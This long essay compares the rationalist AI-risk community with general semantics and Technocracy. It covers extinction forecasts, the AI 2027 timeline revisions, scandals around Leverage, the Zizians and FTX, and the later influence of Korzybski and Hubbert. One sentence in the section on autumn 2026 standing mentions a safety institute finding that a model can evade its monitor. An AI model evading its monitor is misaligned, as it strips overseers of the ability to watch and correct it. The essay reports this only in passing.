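Nobody can score the prediction of extinction yet. Suppose one person thinks a superintelligence would have a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone, and another thinks the chance is 1 per cent. If no superintelligence exists yet, both expect people to be alive in 2026, so human survival so far is not evidence for either view. People could score the two forecasts only if they survived the arrival of a superintelligence, in which case the first person would have a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible.

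The other two predictions do affect the probability of extinction, because the argument depends on them. Suppose that in 2015 someone gave a 50 per cent chance to powerful AI arriving soon, a 50 per cent chance to serious trouble controlling it if it did, and a 20 per cent chance to extinction if both happened:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5 per cent

If this person is now sure that powerful AI is arriving soon and 80 per cent sure that control will be a serious problem, the result is

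1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 per cent

The estimate has more than tripled, but the number for the last step has not changed, because nothing that has happened tests it directly. People disagree most about this step. Yudkowsky recalls putting the risk at around 50 per cent in the early 2010s, and by 2022 he was writing as if disaster were almost certain. Garfinkel, who also took the problem very seriously, put the risk for this century in the low to middle single digits. They disagree mostly about how to judge arguments, so Yudkowsky's better Olympiad forecast does little to settle the matter.

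### Comparison with the Technocrats' forecasts

Technocracy Inc. dropped its 1937 date without comment and then explained away its 1940 date. The AI 2027 authors publish their revisions and list their errors. They moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, following the evidence both times. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had expected slower progress, also describes this pattern. After newspapers misreported one of the changes, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explained the authors' past and current views.

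Yudkowsky has been less forthcoming about why his predicted dates were wrong. He has disowned everything he wrote before 2003, but Garfinkel says this was mainly because Yudkowsky had overlooked the difficulty of alignment. Garfinkel found no public explanation from him of the mistaken dates.

Rationalists usually state probabilities, while Scott's magazine assured readers that he did not guess. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks AI that rapidly improves itself would probably kill everyone, but even so, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists ways the forecast could fail. The AI 2027 authors' forecasts have a possible loophole. In August 2026 they specified that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and admitted that they had been unclear about this before. The condition is reasonable, because they want governments and companies to slow down. But if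 progress is slow and there has been some regulation, they could blame the regulation, much as the Technocrats credited the war with saving the price system.

The forecasters' latest evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. Scott had likewise kept hundreds of charts from the public as too significant to reveal. METR is independent of Anthropic and at least disclosed the cuts and described what was missing. Readers still have to trust METR for the number that moved the AI 2027 forecast by more than a year.

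Opponents can bet against the rationalists on many of these questions. *AI 2027* planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a LessWrong user's wager with Michael Vassar, a former president of Yudkowsky's institute. Mowshowitz was to judge any disagreement about the result, but the July 2025 scores appear to settle the bet in the user's favour.

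Extinction is harder to bet on, because someone who bet on it and won could not collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got around this by paying Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The bet amounts to a 13-year loan at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation. Someone who thought extinction quite unlikely might accept those terms, so the bet is weak evidence of how confident Yudkowsky was.

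## Breakaway groups, FTX and the rationalists' public standing

Readers who have to take a forecast on trust need to know something about the forecasters. Many rationalists in Berkeley share friends, houses and employers. Several people who were part of their social circles or gave them money have been accused of abuse, fraud or murder.

### A small world in Berkeley

Rationalist bloggers often cite one another and share a private vocabulary. They say "updating" for changing one's mind, and "ugh field" for a subject someone avoids because it has become unpleasant to think about. Han found many of these terms useful at first, but thought followers had repeated them until they meant very little. He also thought followers took single ideas from their few approved books, such as James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, and applied them everywhere. In his view, the community was becoming a "fandom"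 rather than a cult, with Scott Alexander as the father figure whose approval everyone wanted. Han read the blogs but never felt drawn to a meetup, so his account is more reliable on the blogs than on how rationalists live.

In Berkeley the same people often meet at work, at home and at parties. When Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people about the community's breakaway groups, they included exes, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. Duncan, a software engineer and a harsh critic, says the social scene's friendships, romances and grants are tied to the organisations that now ask for the public's trust. In December 2025 nearly 500 people gathered in a Berkeley music hall for the Secular Solstice, the community's yearly ceremony, where Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, told them, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Some of the audience worked for AI organisations.

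The overlap between work and private life is a more serious concern than a yearly ceremony, which isolates nobody. Someone who criticises an employer may also be criticising a housemate's partner or a friend's main donor.

MIRI also had little contact with the academic fields it worked in. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to assess MIRI's technical papers, and concluded that the papers amounted to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The next year a respected machine-learning researcher praised a newer MIRI paper, and Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million.

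The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz had a similar experience when a journal asked him to referee a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares on decision theory, the study of how to choose well. He thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear, poorly argued and poorly related to the existing literature. The journal rejected it. In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy* published a related paper by Soares and Ben Levinstein, a professional philosopher, so the ideas could meet academic standards when someone who knew the field helped to present them.

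Some rationalists make the same complaint. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher formerly at MIRI, told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." Someone who has stopped trusting experts and can't check an argument alone may trust whichever friend seems to have thought about it most.

### Leverage Research

Leverage Research, which Geoff Anders founded in 2011, was close to the main rationalist organisations but independent of them. It ran the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013, but many rationalists grew suspicious of it. Brennan reports that Leverage's members had to justify or apologise for their employer at parties, so they went to fewer of them.

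Leverage's researchers wanted a complete theory of psychology, which they called Connection Theory. They used "charting", which meant drawing diagrams of how a person's goals and beliefs fitted together, and "belief reporting", in which a person firmly resolved to tell the truth and then announced what they "really" believed. Someone who announced that they didn't love their partner might end the relationship, even if they had only been irritated that day.

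The researchers eventually noticed that the theory was incomplete and tried other approaches, including bodywork. They came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor, but many later took the occult seriously. Even deciding who would fetch the groceries meant working around other people's beliefs about magic. Leverage split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals, and the original organisation broke up in 2019.

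Leslie (2025), in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, compares Leverage's "debugging" sessions to Scientology. Scientology auditors and Leverage trainers both questioned people at length to find hidden causes of their problems. But Hubbard forbade changes to his method, while Leverage kept changing its own. The freedom to revise did not protect Leverage's researchers, because they had no outside test of whether a revision was an improvement.

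Leverage also provided its researchers with meals, transport and help in a mental health crisis, and handled their mail. The researchers lived together and mostly dated one another. Some of the research groups therefore came close to being high-control groups, although Brennan's interviewees said no single person was to blame. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might be losing sleep because of panic attacks that her own sessions had caused. The groups with practical aims, such as one that developed a cryptocurrency, stayed much more normal.

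### The accounts of 2021

In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage, published a long account of her time there and the symptoms of trauma she had afterwards. Within days Taylor wrote on LessWrong that she had seen much the same at and around MIRI and CFAR.

Taylor worked at MIRI until 2017 and had a psychotic episode that October, in which she believed she was evil and had demonic powers. She described colleagues who thought the world might soon end, researchers who were expected to keep their projects secret even from one another, and people who worried that discussing certain ideas about AI could be dangerous. She argued that these conditions contributed to her breakdown and to other people's.

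Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied that she was blaming the wrong people. He thought the trouble came mainly from a circle influenced by Michael Vassar, who had left the institute's presidency years earlier. Vassar disputed this when the two talked. Alexander reported afterward that they did agree that several related cases of psychosis had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community's social network.

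Nobody has established the cause. About 3 per cent of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives, and the first often comes in early adulthood, so a community of several thousand young adults would see some cases whatever its employers did. But Taylor's case is more closely connected to the main organisations than any other here, because she worked for one of them. Salamon also later admitted that she had been constantly frightened about AI while running CFAR and had hidden plans from critics, which agrees with Taylor's description of the atmosphere.

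### The Zizians

The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchists around Ziz LaSota, whom outsiders usually describe as their leader. LaSota studied computer science, debated AI safety on LessWrong, and then moved to the Bay Area with the stated aim of saving the world. Salamon told the New York Times that LaSota and her friends seemed to have come hoping to be main characters and found they weren't. By 2019 they were openly hostile to the main organisations. That November, police arrested LaSota and three others after they protested in masks at a CFAR alumni reunion.

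The first death came three years later:

| Date and place | Who died | State of the case |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, California | Emma Borhanian, a member, whom the landlord Curtis Lind shot during an attack on him | Two members face charges |
| December 2022, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of a member | Police have connected members to the investigation |
| 17 January 2025, California | Lind, who had survived the first attack and was due to testify | Maximilian Snyder faces a murder charge |
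| 20 January 2025, Vermont | David Maland, a border agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member | Teresa Youngblut faces a murder charge over Maland's death |

In February 2025 police in Maryland arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank, who were living in box trucks on someone else's land. The state charges include gun offences, trespassing and possession of LSD with intent to deliver it, according to Newsday. Zajko is also charged in Vermont with lying on her application to buy the gun that killed Maland, and LaSota faces a federal charge of being an armed fugitive, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense*. LaSota has accused prosecutors of pressing the three to commit perjury by accepting plea deals.

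WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported that seven Zizians were in jail in three states early in 2026, all awaiting trial. Blank left jail on bail that February (Scolforo and Whittle, 2026). In November, the court hearing LaSota's federal gun case learned that she would represent herself (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*).

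Youngblut could face the death penalty. At the first hearing in her case in more than a year, on 28 September 2026, the judge complained about the slow exchange of evidence and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays (2026), *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). Her lawyers dispute the official account. They claim that agents wanted to detain the pair for "alien smuggling" while knowing that Bauckholt, a German, had a valid visa (Elder-Connors (2026), *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*). A week later her attorney wrote that there were reasons to doubt the officers' "accuracy and forthrightness" (quoted in Keays (2026), *‘Substantial concerns’*).

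Brennan believes the violence came directly from the group's ideas, above all an obscure version of decision theory under which a person should always escalate when threatened. The reasoning starts from the sensible idea that a blackmailer has no reason to blackmail you if he can predict that you will never pay. A policy of refusing can therefore protect you, even though refusing leaves you worse off once you have been threatened.

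A policy of always fighting threats fails when the other side can't predict it. Suppose that giving in to a threat means losing 10 points and fighting means losing 100. Someone who always fights loses nothing when this reputation prevents a threat, but loses 100 points instead of 10 when a threat comes anyway. Always fighting is better only if it prevents more than nine threats in ten. An officer who stops a stranger's car knows nothing about the driver's decision theory, so the policy cannot prevent the stop.

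Brennan knew members who had argued for this theory long before anyone died, and notes that Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. This is decent evidence that the ideas could spread without a leader's daily control. But the group has no former members to interview, as Brennan concedes, and no court has yet examined the motives of the people involved in Vermont.

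### Sexual misconduct

In February 2023 TIME published the accounts of seven women connected with effective altruism who described harassment, coercion or assault. A board member of a leading effective altruist charity then acknowledged that he was one of the men in the article and resigned. A month later Bloomberg Businessweek published similar accounts from women in the Bay Area's rationalist and AI safety circles. Several of the women said it was hard to complain because jobs, housing and dating were mixed together.

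CFAR was directly involved in an earlier case. Brent Dill led Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival whose members built a theory of reality partly on a role-playing game. Brennan calls Dill an alleged rapist and reports that members also described pressure to take drugs. When a follower objected to something he had done, Dill would ask several others for their opinions and send the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector.

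Dill had volunteered at CFAR events. An alumni panel considered complaints about him but did not remove him. After women published accusations against him in 2018, CFAR barred him, and in 2019 it published a statement about its own mistakes in the case. CFAR did not run Black Lotus, but by tolerating Dill it gave him a respectability he could use with new people.

None of these reports shows how common misconduct was, because journalists looked for people with something to report. Nobody has surveyed a random sample of rationalists and compared the answers with those of, say, graduate students or software engineers of the same age.

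### The collapse of FTX

FTX harmed far more people than the breakaway groups did. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the exchange, was an effective altruist. When Bankman-Fried was a student, the philosopher William MacAskill encouraged him to earn money in order to give it away. Bankman-Fried worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2017. In November 2022 customers tried to withdraw their deposits and found that about $8 billion was missing, because Bankman-Fried's trading firm had been using the money. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

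His Future Fund had opened only that February and had committed about $160 million by September, much of it to work on AI and other dangers to humanity. Its staff resigned as FTX collapsed and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Open Philanthropy paused most of its new commitments in the same field while it reconsidered how to spend the remaining money. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers asked charities to return money. The parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism agreed to repay about $27 million, and Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had to reach a settlement too.

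Bankman-Fried was therefore close to the leaders of effective altruism, but stood a step further from the rationalists, who mostly knew him as a donor. Critics nevertheless saw a family resemblance in how he reasoned. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary bet with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying the only one. Bankman-Fried was willing to take it, and to go on taking it. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by

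2 × 0.51 = 1.02

so ten rounds raise it by 22 per cent. But the chance that anyone is still alive after ten rounds is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840. Someone who cares only about the expected total should keep playing, which most people take as a reason not to care only about the expected total.

This reasoning might help to explain why he risked other people's deposits, though many financiers have done the same without a philosophical reason. It also contradicted a rationalist text from 2008, in which Yudkowsky wrote that people should refuse to do certain things even when they have a good argument for them, because people are so good at producing arguments for what benefits them.

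### Brennan's explanation

Brennan knew of perhaps half a dozen small groups in the community with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. Yudkowsky had warned his readers about this danger since 2007, so ignorance is not a good explanation. Brennan's explanation begins with the Sequences, which seem to promise that an art of better thinking exists and that people who master it can fix their own lives and help decide humanity's future. This promise appeals most to people with serious problems. Many who joined the worst groups were mentally ill, unemployed or cut off by their families, and could not easily leave because they had nowhere else to go.

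New arrivals found ordinary people who could teach them little more than they could learn from an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook. Most adjusted, but some kept looking for an authority who could make them important. People who believe that AI may soon wipe out humanity, and that depression is stopping them from helping, will try almost anything to cure their depression. Dill convinced followers that he was a genius who would achieve fantastic things once he stopped being depressed, and that any sacrifice for his recovery would therefore be worthwhile.

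Two habits that rationalists admire made matters worse. One is "taking ideas seriously", which means noticing everything that follows from a belief and acting on it. The other is "agency", a willingness to break rules in pursuit of a goal. Long chains of argument are risky for people with these habits. If each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35 per cent. A mathematician who gets a step wrong publishes a bad paper, but someone who acts on the conclusion may hurt people.

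Isolation removed the usual checks on members' beliefs. Someone who hears an absurd idea from four housemates and never hears anyone doubt it may conclude that everyone believes it. The groups that went wrong also spent enormous amounts of time on their members' psychology. One person remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip revealed an intention to betray one's comrades.

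Brennan compares the breakaway groups with Benton House, an early rationalist group house where people also believed they were helping to save the world. Mike Blume arrived there depressed, lonely and unemployed. He learned to drive, got his first programming job and now donates to AI safety and global health charities. He had much the same beliefs and troubles as the people who joined worse groups, but his housemates helped him work towards goals where he could clearly tell whether he had succeeded.

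This comparison is the best part of the argument because it includes a group that turned out well, but it is very small. Brennan interviewed ten people, chosen partly through friendship, who already knew what had happened to each group. People remember a household differently once it has broken up in disgrace. Long conversations about feelings were also common across the Bay Area, and Brennan does not count the groups that had them without coming to harm.

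CFAR was a small organisation that taught psychology to people who worried about the end of the world, yet it never became as disturbed as Leverage. Brennan thinks one reason is that CFAR tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped those that did not seem to help. CFAR's measurements were too weak to show that its workshops improved reasoning, but regular contact with strangers who could go home afterwards may have protected its staff from the worst of what happened at Leverage.

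### Were these groups unusual?

One of Brennan's interviewees suggested that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, "just more interestingly dysfunctional". This is worth a rough check, because newspapers cover a killing with a philosophical motive far more than an ordinary one.

Suppose the community has had 5,000 committed members over 15 years, which makes 75,000 years of membership. Americans commit about 6 killings a year for every 100,000 people, so 5,000 average Americans would commit about

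75,000 × 6 ÷ 100,000 = 4.5

killings in that time. Prosecutors and police have linked the Zizians to the deaths of four victims, leaving out the two members who died. On these figures the total is unremarkable. But rationalists are mostly well-educated people with good prospects, who kill much less often than average. If their usual rate is a tenth of the national one, the expected number falls to 0.45, and four would be a lot. All four also involve a single group, so they are closer to one unlikely event than to four.

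Even such a crude comparison is possible only for the killings. Nobody knows how many high-control groups to expect among 5,000 ambitious young people in the Bay Area, where other movements have also produced such groups.

Most rationalists had nothing to do with any of this. LessWrong's readers are scattered across the world, and the great majority have never lived in a group house or met LaSota. That is a good answer to anyone who calls the whole community a high-control group, but a weaker one to the complaint that its leaders were slow to act on warnings. Leaders are responsible for how they handle people like Dill and Bankman-Fried, however few there are. Rationalists who work on AI also argue that people should prepare for rare disasters, so they can hardly dismiss their own community's disasters for being rare.

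As the community's defenders can fairly point out, much of the evidence comes from its own members. Taylor published on LessWrong, where readers argued with her in hundreds of comments. CFAR described its errors about Dill on its own website, and Brennan's article appeared in a magazine with close ties to the movement. Technocracy Inc. would have expelled all of them. These accounts show that rationalists can examine their failures in public. However, they came out after the harm, usually because an injured person decided to speak, and they are not evidence that anyone could prevent the next failure.

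### Standing in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 made many people curious about the rationalists for the first time. Duncan reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within a day, and that over two dozen members of Congress said something needed to be done. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon that people there really believe AI could kill everyone.

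Critics soon turned their attention to the community Coxon came from. On 16 September, Duncan published a 49-minute essay on the Solstice, the workshops, the Zizians and the movement's donors, arguing that people needed to understand who was making the warning before they could judge it. The next day, Josh Marshall wrote in Talking Points Memo that he had never had much need to learn about rationalists before.

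Maréchal's attack on the "cult of AI", aimed mainly at Musk, appeared the same day. According to Duncan, Musk had just dismissed Coxon's warning as a psy-op. Critics were therefore using the word "cult" for people on opposite sides.

*Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree* (Cathell, 2026), published on 5 October, is the crudest account of the Zizians. Its summary describes them as having "one shared mission", to thwart the rise of AI. They did grow out of a community that feared AI, but the people they allegedly killed were a landlord, a border agent and a member's parents, and none of these deaths would have slowed an AI company.

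Leslie, an outsider who wrote about the breakaway groups a year earlier, was more careful. He called rationalism admirable in many ways and said most rationalists were appalled by the Zizians. But he thought it was no coincidence that people who follow every argument to its conclusion sometimes end up believing fantasies.

Evidence about people matters most where the public has to rely on their character. If a company promises to stop training a dangerous model, the public can reasonably ask who would enforce the promise, who the enforcers' friends are, and whether the same circle failed to notice what Bankman-Fried was doing. Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, which is good evidence that he is sincere but does not show that he is right, because people have given up fortunes for false beliefs.

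The technical argument for AI risk doesn't depend on the rationalists' conduct or reputation. When Britain's AI Security Institute finds that a model can evade its monitor, how seriously to take that finding depends on how well the test was designed.

The scandals do not seem to have reduced the influence of the rationalists' ideas so far. Six months after FTX collapsed, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Bengio, Hassabis and Altman, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Bletchley summit followed in November 2023. But the effect of the FTX scandal is hard to measure, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the sudden interest in AI may have hidden any damage.

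The movements' names have lost more standing. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and many people in the industry blamed effective altruists on the board. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. People who share the rationalists' fears about AI can now stop calling themselves effective altruists and keep their jobs. In 2025 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism", although the company's first investors included some of the movement's best-known donors.

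## What outlived general semantics and Technocracy

Many people who have never heard of Alfred Korzybski or Howard Scott say that the map is not the territory, or complain about technocrats. Other ideas from the two movements turn up in psychotherapy, media studies, science fiction and oil forecasting. A resemblance alone doesn't show that an idea came from either movement, because both founders drew on ideas that were common at the time. Later writers' statements about their own sources are better evidence.

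### The shortened map

Korzybski explained his map image in December 1931, in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society. He imagined a map that put Dresden west of Paris, and said that travellers who relied on it would waste their effort. In *Science and Sanity* he wrote that a map is not the territory, "but, if correct, it has a similar structure to the territory", and that this similarity makes it useful.

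Most people now know only the first half of Korzybski's statement. According to Mapping as Process, Hayakawa dropped the point about structure in 1939, and later writers have usually quoted his version while crediting Korzybski. Anyone could find the error in Korzybski's example map and correct it by moving Dresden. Without the point about structure, the slogan applies equally to every map, so people can use it to dismiss a forecast or a theory without finding a mistake in it. Yudkowsky's use is closer to the original, because he tells readers to make their maps reflect the territory.

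The mathematician Eric Temple Bell made almost the same remark in a 1933 book about numerology, joking that not even the drunkest driver would try to reach a town by crawling across the map. The two men probably didn't arrive at the idea independently, since Korzybski listed Bell among his influences and added a quotation from Bell's book to his own at a late stage. Nobody has established which of them thought of the image first.

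### Albert Ellis and cognitive therapy

Albert Ellis, a New York psychologist, gave up psychoanalysis in 1953 because his patients felt better without getting better. Two years later he founded what is now rational emotive behaviour therapy. *General Semantics and Rational-Emotive Therapy* (Ellis, 1991) describes a woman called Joan who asks Harry to marry her. He refuses, and she decides that he hates her and that she is a bad person. Ellis called the refusal A, the activating event, and her misery C, the consequence. He taught that C comes mostly from B, her beliefs about A. A therapist would point out that Harry may love her and still not want to marry, then look for a hidden demand behind her conclusions, such as a belief that people she likes must always grant her important requests.

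Korzybski's influence is clearest in how Ellis treated the words "I am a bad person". Korzybski objected to using "is" to attach a fixed quality to something. Tobias (2014), writing for the Albert Ellis Institute, gives the example of "the sky is blue", which is not true at all times or for everyone. Ellis said he had read Hayakawa and other general semanticists before designing his therapy, and from them he learned to have patients judge their actions rather than themselves. He also wrote some of his books in E-Prime and credited Korzybski with the idea of "fear of fear", which he applied to patients who panic about having another panic attack.

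Ellis said all this in a lecture in Korzybski's memory, where an audience would expect generous thanks, but he also limited how much he credited to Korzybski. Bertrand Russell had influenced him earlier, and the central idea, that people upset themselves by the view they take of events, came from the Stoic philosopher Epictetus. Ellis also built his treatment on a distinction between wanting something and demanding it, which Korzybski had not clearly made. In other places Ellis wrote only that Korzybski "seems to have predated me", which suggests that he noticed some of the similarities when he reread Korzybski for the lecture.

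The link between Korzybski and cognitive behaviour therapy as a whole is much weaker. The therapy's other founder, the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, named Ellis as one of his influences, according to the Beck Institute's *The Influence of Behavior Therapy and Neo-Freudism*. But Rosner (2018), in *Three Myths and Truths about Beck's Early Years*, used Beck's letters and interviews to trace his interest in patients' thinking to the early 1950s, when he trained under the psychoanalyst David Rapaport. In 1981 Beck wrote that his theory derived from "ego psychology", Rapaport's branch of psychoanalysis. Korzybski does not appear in Rosner's account.

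Beck also tested the psychoanalysts' theory that depressed people wish to suffer, and gave it up when he found that they do not. Korzybski's followers rarely managed this. *A Brief History of Aaron T. Beck, MD, and Cognitive Behavior Therapy* (Beck and Fleming, 2021) counts more than 2,000 trials in which the therapy worked. Its co-author Judith Beck is his daughter and runs the institute they founded together, but independent reviewers also regard the therapy as well supported. None of the trials tested Korzybski's theory of language and sanity, so they are not evidence for it.

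### Media ecology and neuro-linguistic programming

Neil Postman, a professor at New York University, took more from general semantics than Ellis did. In 1970–71 he and Terence Moran started graduate programmes in "media ecology", the study of how each medium affects the way people think. The Institute of General Semantics' *General Semantics Other Fields* quotes Moran as recalling that they based their approach on Korzybski's principles and that Postman liked to call media ecology "general semantics writ large". Postman became editor of *ETC.* in 1976, which supports Moran's account.

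Korzybski argued that the structure of a language affects what its speakers notice. In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), Postman made a similar argument about television, which he thought turned news, politics and religion into entertainment. He also drew heavily on Marshall McLuhan, who had studied the effects of media since the 1950s. Readers can ask Postman's questions about a new medium without knowing any general semantics. His claims about television are harder to check, because it spread at the same time as many other changes in American life.

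Most communication departments ignored Korzybski. Cole and Pelaprat, in *Communication and General Semantics*, blame the governments, armed forces and companies that shaped the field, which wanted to know how propaganda and advertising change opinions. John Dewey's broader ideas about communication also lost ground, although he was one of the most respected philosophers in the United States.

Neuro-linguistic programming (NLP) is a less creditable descendant of general semantics. Richard Bandler, a student, and John Grinder, a linguist, developed it in California in the 1970s by studying successful therapists. Their first book, *The Structure of Magic* (1975), quotes Korzybski on the map and the territory. He had also used the word "neuro-linguistic" before they did. Some of their advice resembles his indexing. For example, if a client says "Everybody hates me", the therapist asks who, specifically.

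NLP's promoters later made bolder claims, including that people's eye movements reveal what kind of thinking they are doing. Many trainers taught that people look up to their right when they lie. In 2012 the psychologist Richard Wiseman and his colleagues filmed people lying and telling the truth and found no such pattern. They then taught the supposed signs to another group, who became no better at spotting lies. Despite these results, companies still pay for NLP courses.

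### Science fiction

Robert Heinlein discovered general semantics through Stuart Chase's *The Tyranny of Words* and attended two of Korzybski's seminars, in 1939 and 1940. In a 1941 speech to science fiction fans in Denver, partly reprinted in *Heinlein and Ellis* (Stockdale, 2007), he said that Korzybski was "at least as great a man as Einstein" and that investigating what one can and cannot know "beats spaceships". He also mistakenly called Korzybski one of the greatest Polish mathematicians and thought he was well over 70. Korzybski was an engineer in his early sixties.

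A. E. van Vogt drew just as clearly on general semantics in *The World of Null-A*, where an Institute of General Semantics governs the Earth and a machine tests candidates for a better life on Venus. He revised the novel in 1970 after harsh criticism and wrote in the introduction that general semantics was a worthwhile subject "here and now".

Both writers exaggerated Korzybski's claims. Van Vogt's hero gains special mental powers, and in Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land* people acquire psychic abilities by learning Martian. The influence of general semantics on Frank Herbert's *Dune* is less certain. Konstantinou reports that Herbert ghostwrote a newspaper column on general semantics for Hayakawa while writing the novel. Herbert therefore knew the subject well, but its link to the novel's order of women with highly trained minds and bodies is a critic's interpretation.

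### Hubbert's oil forecast

M. King Hubbert's forecast of American oil production is the best-known scientific work by a former leader of Technocracy Inc. His Study Course had taught in the 1930s that no industry can grow by a fixed percentage for ever, because its supplies are limited. In 1956, when he worked for Shell, he applied this reasoning to oil. Production starts at zero and must eventually return to zero, and the total in between cannot exceed the amount that people are able to recover. If the rise and fall are symmetrical, production peaks when half the oil is gone:

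years to the peak = (recoverable total ÷ 2 − oil already produced) ÷ yearly production

Americans had produced about 52 billion barrels by then and were producing about 2.5 billion a year. Estimates of the recoverable total ran from 150 to 200 billion barrels. The lower estimate gives (75 − 52) ÷ 2.5, or about 9 years, which puts the peak around 1965. The higher estimate, with growing production averaging 3 billion barrels a year, gives (100 − 52) ÷ 3, or 16 years. Hubbert drew full curves instead of using this shortcut and put the later date at about 1970, which turned out to be right.

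His other forecasts did worse. He expected world production to peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year, but the world produced roughly twice that in 2000 and more in later years. American output did fall for most of the four decades after 1970. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale, and in 2018 output passed the 1970 record.

Hubbert's method requires a fixed total of recoverable oil, but that total kept growing. Higher prices gave companies a reason to look for more oil and develop better ways of extracting it. The Technocrats had also left this effect of prices out of their energy scheme. Hubbert still disliked the price system in the early 1980s, when he argued that money can grow without limit while matter and energy cannot. But readers could use his oil forecast without sharing that view, because they could compare it with published production figures.

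### The technological fix and energy accounting

In 1965 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the phrase "technological fix" for an invention that solves a social problem without requiring people to change their behaviour. He suggested that air conditioners in slums would keep people calmer and prevent summer riots. His argument closely resembles the one Scott had been making since 1921 with his story about streetcars without platforms.

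Johnston found only circumstantial evidence of a connection. Technocrats were active in Chicago, where Weinberg grew up, and he was in contact with Hubbert between 1961 and 1967. But Weinberg never adopted the word "technocracy", and he took one of his main examples, safer cars, directly from the campaigner Ralph Nader. He also wanted engineers to serve elected governments, while Scott wanted to replace politicians. Weinberg ran a large laboratory and wanted new work for it, so he could easily have reached the idea without Scott.

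Johnston also shows that Scott's favourite story was misleading. Streetcar companies were paying compensation to injured passengers and expected the government to impose safer designs if they did not act first. Engineers solved the problem, but lawsuits and the threat of regulation gave their employers a reason to ask them to.

Energy accounting never replaced money anywhere, but a narrower practice became common after the 1973 oil crisis, when researchers began to calculate how much energy a fuel delivers for each unit used to produce it. If an oil well yields 20 units for every one used in drilling and pumping, and a crop-based fuel yields 1.3, the crop-based fuel is a poor source of energy even if a subsidy makes it profitable. The economist Ernst Berndt compared this work with Technocracy in 1982 and treated both as attempts to value things by energy. However, anyone worried about fuel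 supplies might think of making the calculation without Technocracy's influence.

### Technocrats and Elon Musk's grandfather

The engineer William Smyth coined "technocracy" in 1919 for a democracy in which scientists and engineers would serve the people. Scott's movement made the word famous and tied it to abolishing politics. Johnston found that since the 1960s critics have increasingly used it for cold, narrow rule by experts inside ordinary governments. The word can also be a compliment. The Brooklyn Rail notes that the Trump administration's plan for Gaza proposed a "technocratic, apolitical" committee to run the territory. When Mario Draghi, an economist and former central banker, became prime minister of Italy in 2021, Italians called him a technocrat, though Scott had wanted to remove such people from power.

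Technocracy attracted new attention in 2025, when President Trump was talking about acquiring Canada, Greenland and the Panama Canal. All three lie inside the Technate on a 1940 Technocracy Inc. map, which people shared widely online. Brilliant Maps' *The Technate of America* (2025) reproduced the map and pointed out that Elon Musk's maternal grandfather, Joshua Haldeman, supported the plan from 1936 to 1941. Musk was then leading Trump's effort to cut the federal government.

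The map is poor evidence that anyone in Washington was following Scott. The United States took control of the Panama Canal Zone in 1904, long before Technocracy Inc. existed, and in 1946 it offered to buy Greenland for defence.

Haldeman, a chiropractor in Saskatchewan, was a Technocrat. His membership shows that the movement reached professionals on the Canadian prairies and that Musk could have heard of it from his family. It does not show that Musk learned his politics from Haldeman, who died in 1974, when Musk was two. By then Haldeman had also left Technocracy, which wanted to abolish money, for Social Credit, a party that wanted to give people more of it. Musk has joked about a "Martian Technocracy", so he knows the term, but his fortune consists mostly of company shares, which could not exist in the Technate.

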